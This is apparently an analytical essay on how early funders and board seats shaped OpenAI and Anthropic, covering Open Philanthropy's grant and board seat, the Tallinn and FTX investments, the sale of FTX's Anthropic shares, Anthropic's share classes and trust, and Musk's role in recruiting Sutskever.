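OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10 million a year, which OpenAI could spend on anything, including more capable models. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Good Ventures, the foundation Open Philanthropy advises, published the same terms.

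Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art and openly aimed to build "transformative AI". By this it meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, and that Vicarious, an AI company that published much less about its research, might also fit. DeepMind already had Google's money. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that philanthropists can rarely make much difference at industry labs, but that OpenAI was an exception because it was a non-profit.

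The grant was much larger than any that Open Philanthropy had recommended for groups working only on the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy's main reason for it was that OpenAI would probably matter far more than those groups if transformative AI came within 20 years. In 2018, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI coming that soon at 10% or more. ChatGPT came out less than six years after the grant, so Open Philanthropy was right about which lab to watch. But at a more important lab, a good director can do more good and money that speeds up the lab can do more harm.

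Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had unusually close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and suggested that existing relationships between the two staffs would help them talk productively.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify the leading labs, and that it had discussed the grant with those advisers. If Amodei and Christiano took part, OpenAI's own staff were helping to decide whether OpenAI was worth funding. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, and few people outside the labs could have judged the labs well in 2017. Still, a funder with no friends at OpenAI might have bargained harder, for instance over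 what would happen to the board seat after three years, which the published terms don't cover.

### How long $10 million lasted

The tax returns in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show what OpenAI's non-profit received and spent each year. In 2017 it spent $28.7 million, so $10 million covered 4.2 months of spending. The last column below shows how the accounts would have looked without the grant, assuming OpenAI spent the same amount and found no other money.

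| Year | Donations | Spending | What $10 million covered | Net assets at year's end | Net assets without the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 4.2 months | $7.1 million | –$2.9 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 2.3 months | $2.2 million | –$17.8 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million (non-profit only) | probably less than 2.3 months | $30.8 million | not comparable |

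This assumes one payment in each calendar year, which seems right. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists Good Ventures among the major donors of 2018. OpenAI also can't have recorded the whole $30 million in 2017, because Musk probably gave about $10 million that year before he stopped, and together those sums exceed OpenAI's total donations for the year.

The non-profit's reported spending of $3.3 million in 2019 understates what OpenAI spent. Most of the lab had moved into the new for-profit company, which OpenAI described in its return for that year as a way "to help rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". The figure leaves out most of that company's costs, and even includes a negative sum for salaries. The lab as a whole almost certainly spent more in 2019 than in 2018, so the last payment of $10 million covered less than 2.3 months, rather than the three years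 the non-profit's figure would suggest. Altogether, the grant paid for between six and a half and nine months of OpenAI's work.

The last payment can't have mattered much, since Microsoft invested a hundred times as much that July. The earlier ones came when OpenAI had very little in reserve. If Musk had kept up his quarterly gifts, he would have given another $10 million in the second half of 2017. Open Philanthropy's first payment happened to be the same amount, so it made up for the gifts he skipped, although Open Philanthropy had agreed to it months earlier.

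Without the grant, OpenAI would have had to find $17.8 million elsewhere by the end of 2018 or spend less. Without other funding, it would have had to cut its spending over the two years by about 22%, from $80.2 million to $62.4 million. Even after such a serious cut, the lab would have grown a great deal from 2016, when it spent $11.2 million. Net assets (what an organisation owns minus what it owes) are only a rough guide to cash, so the cut might have been larger or smaller.

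In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years. The non-profit's net assets that month would have covered about two weeks of spending, so Altman was almost certainly counting on investors.

### Would someone else have paid?

People close to Open Philanthropy and critics of the grant have argued publicly about the grant's effect. One defender, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked with Karnofsky, thought there was essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. That is plainly right, since OpenAI had launched 15 months earlier. The defender's more interesting claim was that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner, and so would have set up its for-profit company and raised its next funds before 2019. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more.

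Many critics accept that OpenAI would have existed anyway, but worry that the grant let it move faster, by giving it more money or saving it from a worse deal with investors. They also ask why OpenAI would have given Open Philanthropy a board seat if it had good alternatives. The defender answered that large early backers often get seats, and that Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. The negotiation gives this answer some support, because OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research and Open Philanthropy proposed the rest.

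One critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model so impressive that a company like Microsoft invests a huge sum. The chance that at least one of *n* draws succeeds is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

OpenAI received $116.7 million in donations from 2017 to 2019. If it had spent all of this on draws, Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have raised its chance of success from 58% to 69%. But if OpenAI could have spent the whole $1 billion that its founders announced in 2015, its chance would have been above 99.9% with or without the grant. As the critic acknowledged, $30 million matters much less to a lab with plenty of other money.

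The 1% figure is invented, and the urn comparison ignores that researchers learn from their failures. Still, the critic was right that some experiments need a lot of money at once. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to spend up to $12 million on more chips for OpenAI. With $10 million less, he might have had to put off most of that spending.

The defender, who had seen Vicarious raise money while serving as one of its directors, rejected the comparison. Vicarious's investors had put money in because the company's story excited them and they saw modest progress. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have survived without the grant if it made enough progress to raise $30 million, at whatever price investors would pay, rather than a breakthrough worth $1 billion. It could then have continued to its next result.

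OpenAI's later experience partly supports this. By January 2018 Brockman had found investors much keener than donors, and Khosla alone went on to invest $50 million. But Khosla thought his own investment looked foolhardy, even though by then he could judge OpenAI by work the grant had helped pay for. Vicarious also had shares to sell, whereas in the autumn of 2017 OpenAI had none, and its founders were still arguing with Musk about who would own any it issued.

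### A pledge that OpenAI couldn't use

The defender added that, in theory, OpenAI could have drawn on the original donors' promise of up to $1 billion. The 2026 trial makes this hard to believe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, accused Musk of using his promises of money to bully the other founders. Savitt was arguing one side of the case, but Musk did threaten by email in September 2017 to stop funding OpenAI, which fits the accusation. OpenAI could hardly count on the promised money when its largest donor was withholding it to get his way.

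The other donors did not make up the difference. OpenAI wanted $100 million for 2018 and raised only half of that, including Good Ventures' payment. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that Musk's departure led to questions about whether OpenAI could raise money without him.

The pledge looked more reliable in 2016, when OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were discussing the grant and Musk was paying regularly. If Open Philanthropy had declined, OpenAI might have asked him for another $10 million a year and got it. OpenAI would then have depended on him even more when he demanded control in 2017, and his co-founders might have found it harder to refuse. Limiting that dependence may have been the grant's most important effect, though nobody seems to have planned it.

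So Open Philanthropy's money was probably hard to replace in late 2017 and early 2018, and easy to replace by 2019. The defender even hoped that the grant had slowed AI down. That could be true if it kept OpenAI a charity for longer and delayed much larger sums from investors. But the grant also paid for research, some of which helped attract those investors.

### Karnofsky on the board

Karnofsky planned to press OpenAI to do alignment research where he saw promising work, to study future policy problems closely and to concentrate on high-quality basic research. Basic research could easily make models more capable as well as safer.

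Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board at a good time to have influence. The 2017 tax return names only five directors: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark. Musk tried to take control that year. Karnofsky was also a director when OpenAI set up its for-profit company and accepted Microsoft's money. How he voted on any of this is not public. By 2022 the board had nine members, so each director's share of the vote was little more than half what it had been in 2017.

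In March 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements" with OpenAI. Less than a year later Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that there had been "plenty of disagreements" about what a commitment to safety meant, though he thought OpenAI's leaders were passionately committed to it. Perhaps he was doing his job as a director, which includes disagreeing at times. Open Philanthropy may also have misjudged how far OpenAI's leaders shared its views.

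When Wiblin asked whether he had made a useful contribution, Karnofsky said he didn't think it appropriate to separate his own actions from OpenAI's, because a director is part of the organisation. This is a fair reason for a serving director not to discuss his contribution, because colleagues may stop speaking freely to someone who later claims credit for their decisions.

The defender of the grant said that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance, and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand report, someone at Open Philanthropy believed that the board seat had led to good changes but couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. These accounts all come from the funder's side, and none identifies a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky.

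Even OpenAI's safety research is hard to credit to the board seat. In the same interview, Karnofsky described a joint project with DeepMind in which people judged an AI's attempts at a backflip and the AI learned from their judgements. It was the kind of work he wanted, because nobody had to write down a precise definition of a good backflip. But the researchers, who included Christiano and Amodei, published it in June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, and they would almost certainly have done it without Karnofsky.

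### Who took over the seat

In 2018 Karnofsky said the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was only filling it. Later he told Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that the grant had bought a seat "for a few years", to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He stayed until 2021, about two years after the last payment. He gave up the seat because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy had expected friendships to help the partnership, but they led to the loss of its place on the board.

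Before that, some of the same friends may have complained to the board. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a *New York Times* report that researchers who went on to start Anthropic first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left when this failed. Karnofsky was probably still a director, since OpenAI's tax returns list him for both 2020 and 2021. If so, his seat gave him a say in a dispute over the sort of governance problem he had joined the board to oversee. But he could hardly be impartial, because one of the people leaving was his future partner in Anthropic's success.

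Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. People who follow the two organisations disagree about whether she took over Open Philanthropy's seat or simply became a director. The published terms did not give Open Philanthropy the right to choose a successor. Its payments had ended and OpenAI had Microsoft's money, so Open Philanthropy had little to bargain with if the other directors wanted someone else.

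### The firing of Altman

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the board in 2023. The remaining six directors couldn't agree on replacements. On 17 November 2023 four of them fired Altman: Toner, Sutskever, the technology executive Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. According to Hunt, the board accused Altman of telling some staff one thing and others the opposite.

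Altman returned within days, after negotiations that involved the board and Microsoft. Emmett Shear, one of the interim chief executives, earned $3,720 in the role, according to ProPublica. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

Toner's vote could have been decisive. If firing Altman required a majority of all six directors, it required all four of the votes for it, and an ally of Altman in her seat could have blocked it. Leaving her seat empty would not have prevented the firing, because the other three would have been a majority of five. So the choice of Toner in 2021 may have mattered a great deal, and if she got her seat because Karnofsky had held one earlier, the grant may have mattered a great deal too. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for the firing, and Toner no longer worked there.

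In 2023, the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't make the removal last, because OpenAI by then depended on Microsoft and on staff who wanted him back. Even a director chosen by Open Philanthropy would have faced this problem, which weakens some critics' claim that losing the seat destroyed most of the grant's value. Open Philanthropy's plan had relied much more on persuasion than on votes, and persuasion works best while the people in charge want to listen.

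### The questions Open Philanthropy set itself

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally each year, and more thoroughly after three years if it was considering renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how well the two organisations agreed on the main risks. When deciding on renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing AI risks, whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one, or both.

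OpenAI remained a leading lab. No published review answers the other questions. The non-profit received only $2.7 million from all its donors in 2020, so Open Philanthropy cannot have renewed its grant to the non-profit at $10 million a year. That doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was disappointed, because another $10 million would have given it little influence over a lab that had just received $1 billion.

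Karnofsky had also publicly relaxed the test in 2018, when he said Open Philanthropy would be happy to continue the relationship if OpenAI became a good influence, "whether that is attributable or partly attributable to us or not". This is a sensible way to decide whether a lab deserves more support, but not whether the board seat was worth having, since OpenAI might have become just as good an influence without Karnofsky.

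In his later interview with Patel, he said taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits, but he didn't name any. He had left the board by then, so he could no longer cite being part of the organisation as a reason not to give details, though he may still have had a duty to keep its discussions confidential.

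## Anthropic's first two rounds: Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX

When Dario Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 to start a company, he already knew many of the funders who feared AI. Karnofsky, whose organisation had paid for part of OpenAI's work, was Amodei's brother-in-law. By the end of April 2022 Anthropic had raised $704 million, mostly from people in or near effective altruism. That was about five times what donors gave OpenAI's non-profit in its first five years.

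Anthropic could probably have raised its Series A elsewhere. This is less clear for the Series B, because one backer supplied 86% of it, at a price that new investors were still paying a year later.

### Who put in the money

In early 2021 Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn "among others", according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). The two men knew each other through effective altruism. Tallinn led the $124 million Series A that May. The other named investors were Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum.

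Anthropic did not say how much each of them paid, but later reports allow a rough estimate for Tallinn. *Forbes* believes he invested about $60 million over the two rounds, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. It valued his stake at $15.6 billion when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. That is 188 million shares, or about 19 million before what seems to have been a ten-for-one split. To get that many for $60 million, he must have spent about $45 million in the Series A, when shares were cheaper, and $15 million in the Series B. So he probably supplied a little over a third of the first round, or more if he sold any shares before 2026.

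Tallinn has said that he invests in AI companies to displace money from careless investors. He also told an Estonian newspaper that he invests so that he can be present and talk to the people there. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that a company focused on safety was a great thing to have but was also "proliferation". NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites CNBC's sources as saying that he did not expect to make a profit.

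Bankman-Fried led the $580 million Series B in April 2022. FTX and his trading firm, Alameda, put in about $500 million, and everyone else put in about $80 million. Anthropic named Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda, and Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, among the investors. McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt. Alameda had also donated to OpenAI in 2018, before FTX existed.

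Bankman-Fried explained his motive years later in an interview from prison, which Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* recounts. He said that he and his colleagues "cared about AI companies being responsible", and that Anthropic seemed much more committed to that than the other major companies. He had talked to Amodei not long after Amodei left OpenAI. His account fits what he believed at the time, and would make him a safety-motivated funder. But he had also cited the investment in an appeal to the Supreme Court two months before Anthropic's listing, so he had a reason to present it favorably.

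### What Anthropic was worth

Published figures for Anthropic's early value differ. NDTV Profit cites the data company PitchBook's figure of $461 million for the Series A, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million.

Share prices help settle this. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on the company's filings, lists 48.6 million Series A shares at about $2.57 each. If the company was worth $623 million after the round, those shares made up almost exactly 20% of it, which looks like a negotiated figure. PitchBook may have left out shares Anthropic had set aside for future staff.

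The higher figure also fits FTX's stake better. FTX's 44.5 million shares made up 13.56% of Anthropic after the Series B, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). Anthropic must therefore have had about 328 million shares after that round and 277 million before it. A valuation of $623 million implies 243 million shares after the Series A, while $461 million implies only 180 million. With the lower valuation, Anthropic would have had to create nearly 100 million shares for its staff within a year, which is unlikely.

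| Round | Price per share | Amount raised | Value of the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $2.57 | $124 million | $623 million |
| Series B, April 2022 | $11.23 | $580 million | about $3.7 billion |
| Series C, spring 2023 | $11.23 | about $450 million | about $4 billion |
| Series D, January 2024 | $30.00 | up to $5.5 billion | $18.1 billion |

Dividing FTX's $500 million investment by its 13.56% share gives Anthropic's value after the Series B. That share had fallen to the often-quoted 8% by 2024, after Anthropic issued more shares to others.

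Head Topics and Blockworks date FTX's purchase to 2021, but Notice.co dates the Series B to 28 April 2022. At $11.23 each, 44.5 million shares cost almost exactly $500 million, so FTX's money was almost certainly part of the Series B and not a separate, earlier deal. FTX may have agreed to the purchase, or paid some of the money, in 2021.

### Could Anthropic have found another Series A?

No rival offer for the Series A is on record. Amodei approached other people, but we don't know who they were or what they said. The terms he got are the best evidence that he had a choice of investors.

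Anthropic's founders sold a fifth of their company for $124 million, whereas DeepMind's had given up nearly half of theirs for about £1.7 million. Anthropic's lead investor didn't take a board seat. Khosla had valued OpenAI at $1 billion when it had more than three years of work behind it. Investors valued Anthropic at more than half as much when it was less than six months old, because its founders had helped to build GPT-3.

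Schmidt's presence also suggests that interest in the company went beyond people who shared Tallinn's fears. But neither announcement names a conventional venture capital firm. Such firms had backed other companies started by former OpenAI staff, so it seems more likely that Anthropic's founders avoided them than that every firm turned Anthropic down. When the round closed, Amodei said he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission" and that he expected to concentrate on research for the time being. The plan to concentrate on research is more informative than the praise, because a venture capital firm with a large stake might not have been happy to wait for a product.

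If Tallinn alone had declined, the other investors could easily have replaced his $45 million. Moskovitz was worth billions and could have done it himself. Even if nobody had, Anthropic would have had about $79 million, enough to last a year and a half at the rate OpenAI spent in 2018, when it spent $51.5 million.

Replacing all the safety-motivated investors at once would have been harder. Without them, Anthropic would have needed a venture capital firm, which would probably have wanted a board seat. That might have mattered in 2022, when Anthropic had trained Claude and chose not to release it. The firm's director would have had good reason to argue for releasing it before anyone else had a similar product. If the board had agreed, the public would have had something like ChatGPT several months sooner. So the safety-motivated money may have slowed AI down, although one director would not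 have decided the matter alone.

Tallinn therefore seems to be right that Anthropic would have existed without him. His critics could still say that he and the other funders made it easier for the founders to start the kind of lab they wanted, and that the founders might have hesitated if venture capital had been their only choice. But several of the founders had already quit OpenAI together, and it's hard to believe they would have given up over a board seat.

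### Who else had $500 million in spring 2022?

FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, or $12.5 million for each of its roughly 40 employees, when the company had nothing to sell. Few other investors could have put in that much, and even fewer would have wanted to.

Microsoft had the money but was already backing OpenAI. Most other large technology companies did not spend heavily on language models until ChatGPT's release, which was still seven months away. Moskovitz could have afforded it, but he doesn't appear on the list of Series B investors, perhaps because the price was more than four times what he had paid 11 months earlier. Several venture capital firms might together have provided part of the sum. But even Khosla's $50 million for OpenAI had been an unusually large bet for such a firm, and by spring 2022 technology shares were falling.

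The price of the next round gives the best clue to what others would have paid. Notice.co lists the Series C shares of spring 2023 at $11.23, the same price FTX had paid, which fits the company's reported value of $4 billion. So new investors, led by the venture firm Spark Capital, paid no more per share than Bankman-Fried had, even though ChatGPT had become famous and Anthropic had done another year of work. Press reports from early 2023 put Google's first investment at about $300 million for a tenth of the company, which would mean Google paid slightly less per share.

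This suggests that in 2022 FTX paid more than almost anyone else would have. Another possible explanation is that investors in 2023 didn't want to pay a high price for new Anthropic shares because they knew FTX's liquidators would soon have to sell a large block of existing ones.

A lower price would have forced Anthropic to accept less money or give up more of the company. In the Series B, it sold about 16% of itself for $580 million. At half the price, it would have had to sell 27% to raise the same amount. Its founders might have preferred to raise $200 million and seek more later.

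Investors became much keener on Anthropic during 2023. Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion, and Google promised another $2 billion a month later. In January 2024 new shares cost $30, nearly three times what FTX had paid. FTX's $500 million was therefore very hard to replace in April 2022 but easy by the end of 2023. As a guess, other investors might have supplied $100 million to $200 million of it in 2022, which would put the replaceable share *r* between 0.2 and 0.4 for the first year and close to 1 after two years.

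### What the money bought, and whether Anthropic could have waited

Anthropic said the Series B would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. That meant training large models, which required paying for chips. It also planned to hire, but salaries can't have been the main expense. Even at $500,000 a year each, its 40 employees would have cost $20 million a year, and FTX's money would have paid them for 25 years.

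Computing was far more expensive. In its 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months. At that rate, FTX's $500 million would have lasted nine months.

Anthropic could almost certainly have survived for a year without FTX. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, the $124 million from the Series A would have lasted until autumn 2023, and the other Series B investors' $80 million another year and a half. Anthropic's computing bills were probably higher than OpenAI's had been, but it could have kept its staff together by training smaller models, as most research groups do when they are short of money.

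Anthropic might even have built the first Claude without FTX's money. It trained that model in spring 2022, at about the time the Series B closed, so it may have paid for most of the work with the Series A, unless FTX handed over its money in 2021. A smaller Anthropic with a working Claude would still have attracted a lot of interest after ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic would have lost several months to a year of large-scale work between mid-2022 and mid-2023. It would also have had less cash when it negotiated with Google, Spark and Amazon. Investors can ask for more from a company that needs their money soon, so Anthropic might have had to accept terms that it was able to refuse. Amazon, for example, might have insisted on voting shares. Its own accounts describe its Anthropic shares as "nonvoting preferred stock", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

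FTX therefore probably determined how large Anthropic was and how fast it moved for about a year, but not whether it existed. No other investor in either round mattered as much, though Bankman-Fried had the weakest claim to the money he invested.

### What happened to the shares when FTX failed

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. He had used some of the missing money to invest in companies such as Anthropic, so FTX's customers unknowingly paid for part of the AGI lab's growth.

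The collapse did Anthropic little harm because FTX had already paid. If Bankman-Fried had promised the money in yearly instalments, as Open Philanthropy did with its grant to OpenAI, Anthropic would not have received most of it.

The shares passed to John Ray, the lawyer who took over FTX and whose job was to recover as much cash as possible for its creditors. He had no reason to care how Anthropic developed AI. FTX's shares carried no votes, so he could only hold or sell them. He couldn't, for example, vote for a quick sale of Anthropic to a larger company.

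A court approved the sale in February 2024. The next month FTX's estate sold about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million to roughly two dozen buyers. The largest buyer, an Abu Dhabi government fund called ATIC Third International Investment Company, paid $500 million for 16.7 million shares, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic*. Those shares were nearly 3% of Anthropic. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, bought almost $100 million worth, and Fidelity funds bought $44 million worth. The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares in May and June for a little over $450 million.

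Together the sales brought in $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The buyers paid about $30 a share, the same as investors in Anthropic's own round that January, so they got no discount for FTX's bankruptcy or the shares' lack of votes. This suggests that investors in a successful AI lab hardly care about votes, which was good news for later founders who wanted to raise money without giving up control.

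Some of FTX's customers wanted the estate to wait. One of them, Sunil Kavuri, said he had expected the stake to become one of FTX's most valuable assets. At the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, the same shares would have been worth about $43 billion, or 32 times what the estate got for them. But Ray had to repay people who had lost their savings, so he couldn't easily gamble on a single company, and he could not have known the price would rise so far.

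Tallinn hoped his investment would keep out less careful investors. FTX's investment did so for only about two years. By June 2024 its shares belonged to an Abu Dhabi government fund, a trading firm and ordinary investment funds. A funder who chooses a lab for its values can't control who will own his shares after him, so the shares' lack of votes turned out to be a better safeguard than Bankman-Fried's motives. If the shares kept their terms in the sale, the Abu Dhabi fund bought only a claim on Anthropic's profits.

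### Who controls Anthropic

The same terms that protected Anthropic from FTX's creditors also kept safety-motivated backers from restraining it. Tallinn, for example, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. That same year, Anthropic released Claude and set out to raise money for a much larger model. If Tallinn objected, he had no board seat from which to do so. After Amazon and Google invested, Anthropic no longer needed his money, so he could not pressure the company by threatening to withhold it.

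Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, after both early rounds, rather than relying on investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust elects a majority of the board. In theory, the directors it chooses can put safety ahead of profit without fearing that shareholders will remove them.

Anthropic has since become a public company. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after it had sold about 980 million of them at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion if every option and convertible security became a share. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the classes of shares:

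| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other investors | one vote per share |
| F | a company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | election and removal of a majority of directors, now four of seven |
| N | mostly business partners | nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
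| E | employees other than the founders | votes on a few issues |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders also holds ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the total vote. This raises their share of the vote from 50.1% to about 61% if they vote together.

*Forbes* estimates that Tallinn owns 1.15% of Anthropic, down from perhaps 7% after the Series A, because the company has issued many more shares since. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, many times the value of his. Large holders like him may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares, so he is a billionaire mostly on paper for now, but the gains could eventually pay for a lot of safety work.

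The trust has kept its power to choose most of the board even though far richer investors have come in since 2023. But it may depend more on the founders than its formal powers suggest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thought it looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, the trust is a much weaker check on Anthropic itself than on its shareholders.

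Business partners may also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and several chip makers and data-centre operators are also shareholders. A supplier that can delay chip shipments has some power over a lab, whatever class of shares the supplier holds. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, so no single investor could threaten it as Musk once threatened OpenAI.

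Class N shares could also gain votes later, because they generally turn into ordinary voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If one of these partners went bankrupt as FTX did, whoever bought its stake would get votes that the partner never had. This would make little difference while the founders hold their special share. But if the company that holds that share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. Ordinary shareholders would then have much more say over most matters, and the trust would have to keep control of the board without the support of the founders' majority.

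## What the backers gave besides money: names, recruits and endorsement

Money should be the easiest contribution to replace, because one backer's dollar buys as many chips as another's. But a backer can also lend a famous name, win over a recruit or vouch for a lab to people who distrust it, and few others may be able to do the same. Musk relied on this argument when he told the jury that his reputation and ideas counted in addition to his $38 million.

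### A name on the door

In June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman asked Musk to do more than help govern the lab. Even if Musk had no time, Altman wrote in an email, being "publicly supportive" would probably be "really helpful for recruiting" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that by November Musk had agreed he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement".

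A name helps by changing what outsiders believe. Suppose investors think an odd new lab has a 5% chance of being any good. A well-known backer supports half of the good projects he sees and a tenth of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a project he supports is good is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.21$$

His support raises the lab's chances in investors' eyes from 5% to about 20%. But if he supports 40% of bad projects, it raises them to only about 6%. So an endorsement persuades people only if they think the backer is choosy, and investing a lot of money is a good way to look choosy.

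This is why it mattered that outsiders couldn't tell which of OpenAI's nine original donors had paid. YC Research never gave any money. The launch post also listed Brockman, but Newsday (2026) reported his testimony that he had not personally invested any money in OpenAI. That testimony does not rule out a donation.

The list can't have done much to attract the founding team, who had received job offers weeks before it came out and already knew who was behind the lab. It may have reassured later recruits. It did little to bring in other rich donors. Altman had wanted Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz to govern the lab with him and Musk, and in October 2015 he hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" as a donor. None of the three was on the list in December, so even Musk's name had not been enough to persuade them to join it.

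DeepMind's third round is a better test of how much a backer's name mattered. After Founders Fund declined to lead, Chau more than made up for its money but lacked its reputation, and other investors reportedly held back. If so, they probably wanted the reassurance of a well-known lead. Founders Fund also had a director on DeepMind's board, so other investors may have wondered whether he knew of a problem, which is why losing a famous backer can do more damage than never having had one.

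It is harder to tell how much Thiel's name helped DeepMind before that. Investors in early 2012 paid about six times the price he had paid, but by then the company also had staff and a year of work to show them.

### Who recruited Sutskever?

Ilya Sutskever was the recruit OpenAI most wanted. He had helped build AlexNet, and he confirmed in court that he had turned down a $6 million salary at Google, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 each and raised the offer to $275,000 the day after the launch. Brockman listed him as a special case, so Sutskever may have received more.

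Musk says he recruited Sutskever to OpenAI. In a podcast that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said he competed with Hassabis, who wanted Sutskever to stay at Google: "It was mostly Demis on one side and me on the other." Musk said Sutskever went back and forth, and called the hire "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success. The Decoder reported that Musk said at the trial that Larry Page refused to speak to him again after the hire.

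Brockman told the jury that he was the one who finally got Sutskever to agree to leave Google. According to Local News Matters, he said Sutskever would commit and then waver. Brockman talked to him several times and got a yes by text message just before the launch.

The emails from launch day support Brockman's account of this last step. That morning Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. Musk asked, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?", which suggests he wasn't closing the deal himself. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. But Musk also offered to call anyone uncertain "personally too", so he had probably called some of them already.

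Both men could be telling the truth, since Musk may have made it easier for Sutskever to say yes before Brockman got his answer. Musk's influence depends on whether Sutskever would have joined without him. On 20 November, when Altman still planned to attach the lab to Y Combinator, he already intended to put Sutskever on the lab's board. So the idea and the colleagues had probably attracted Sutskever before Musk took a larger part. His wavering suggests that they might not have been enough to keep him, and Musk could promise him that the lab would have money, so Musk probably mattered more in keeping Sutskever than in attracting him in the first place.

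Altman once gave Musk more credit than that, telling him in a February 2023 text message, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (Fortune, 2026). He was asking Musk to stop attacking OpenAI in public, so he had a reason to flatter him. But this was a year before the first lawsuit, when he had no legal reason to play down Musk's part. Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, KION reported. He may have needed an ally with Musk's money and confidence to change his mind.

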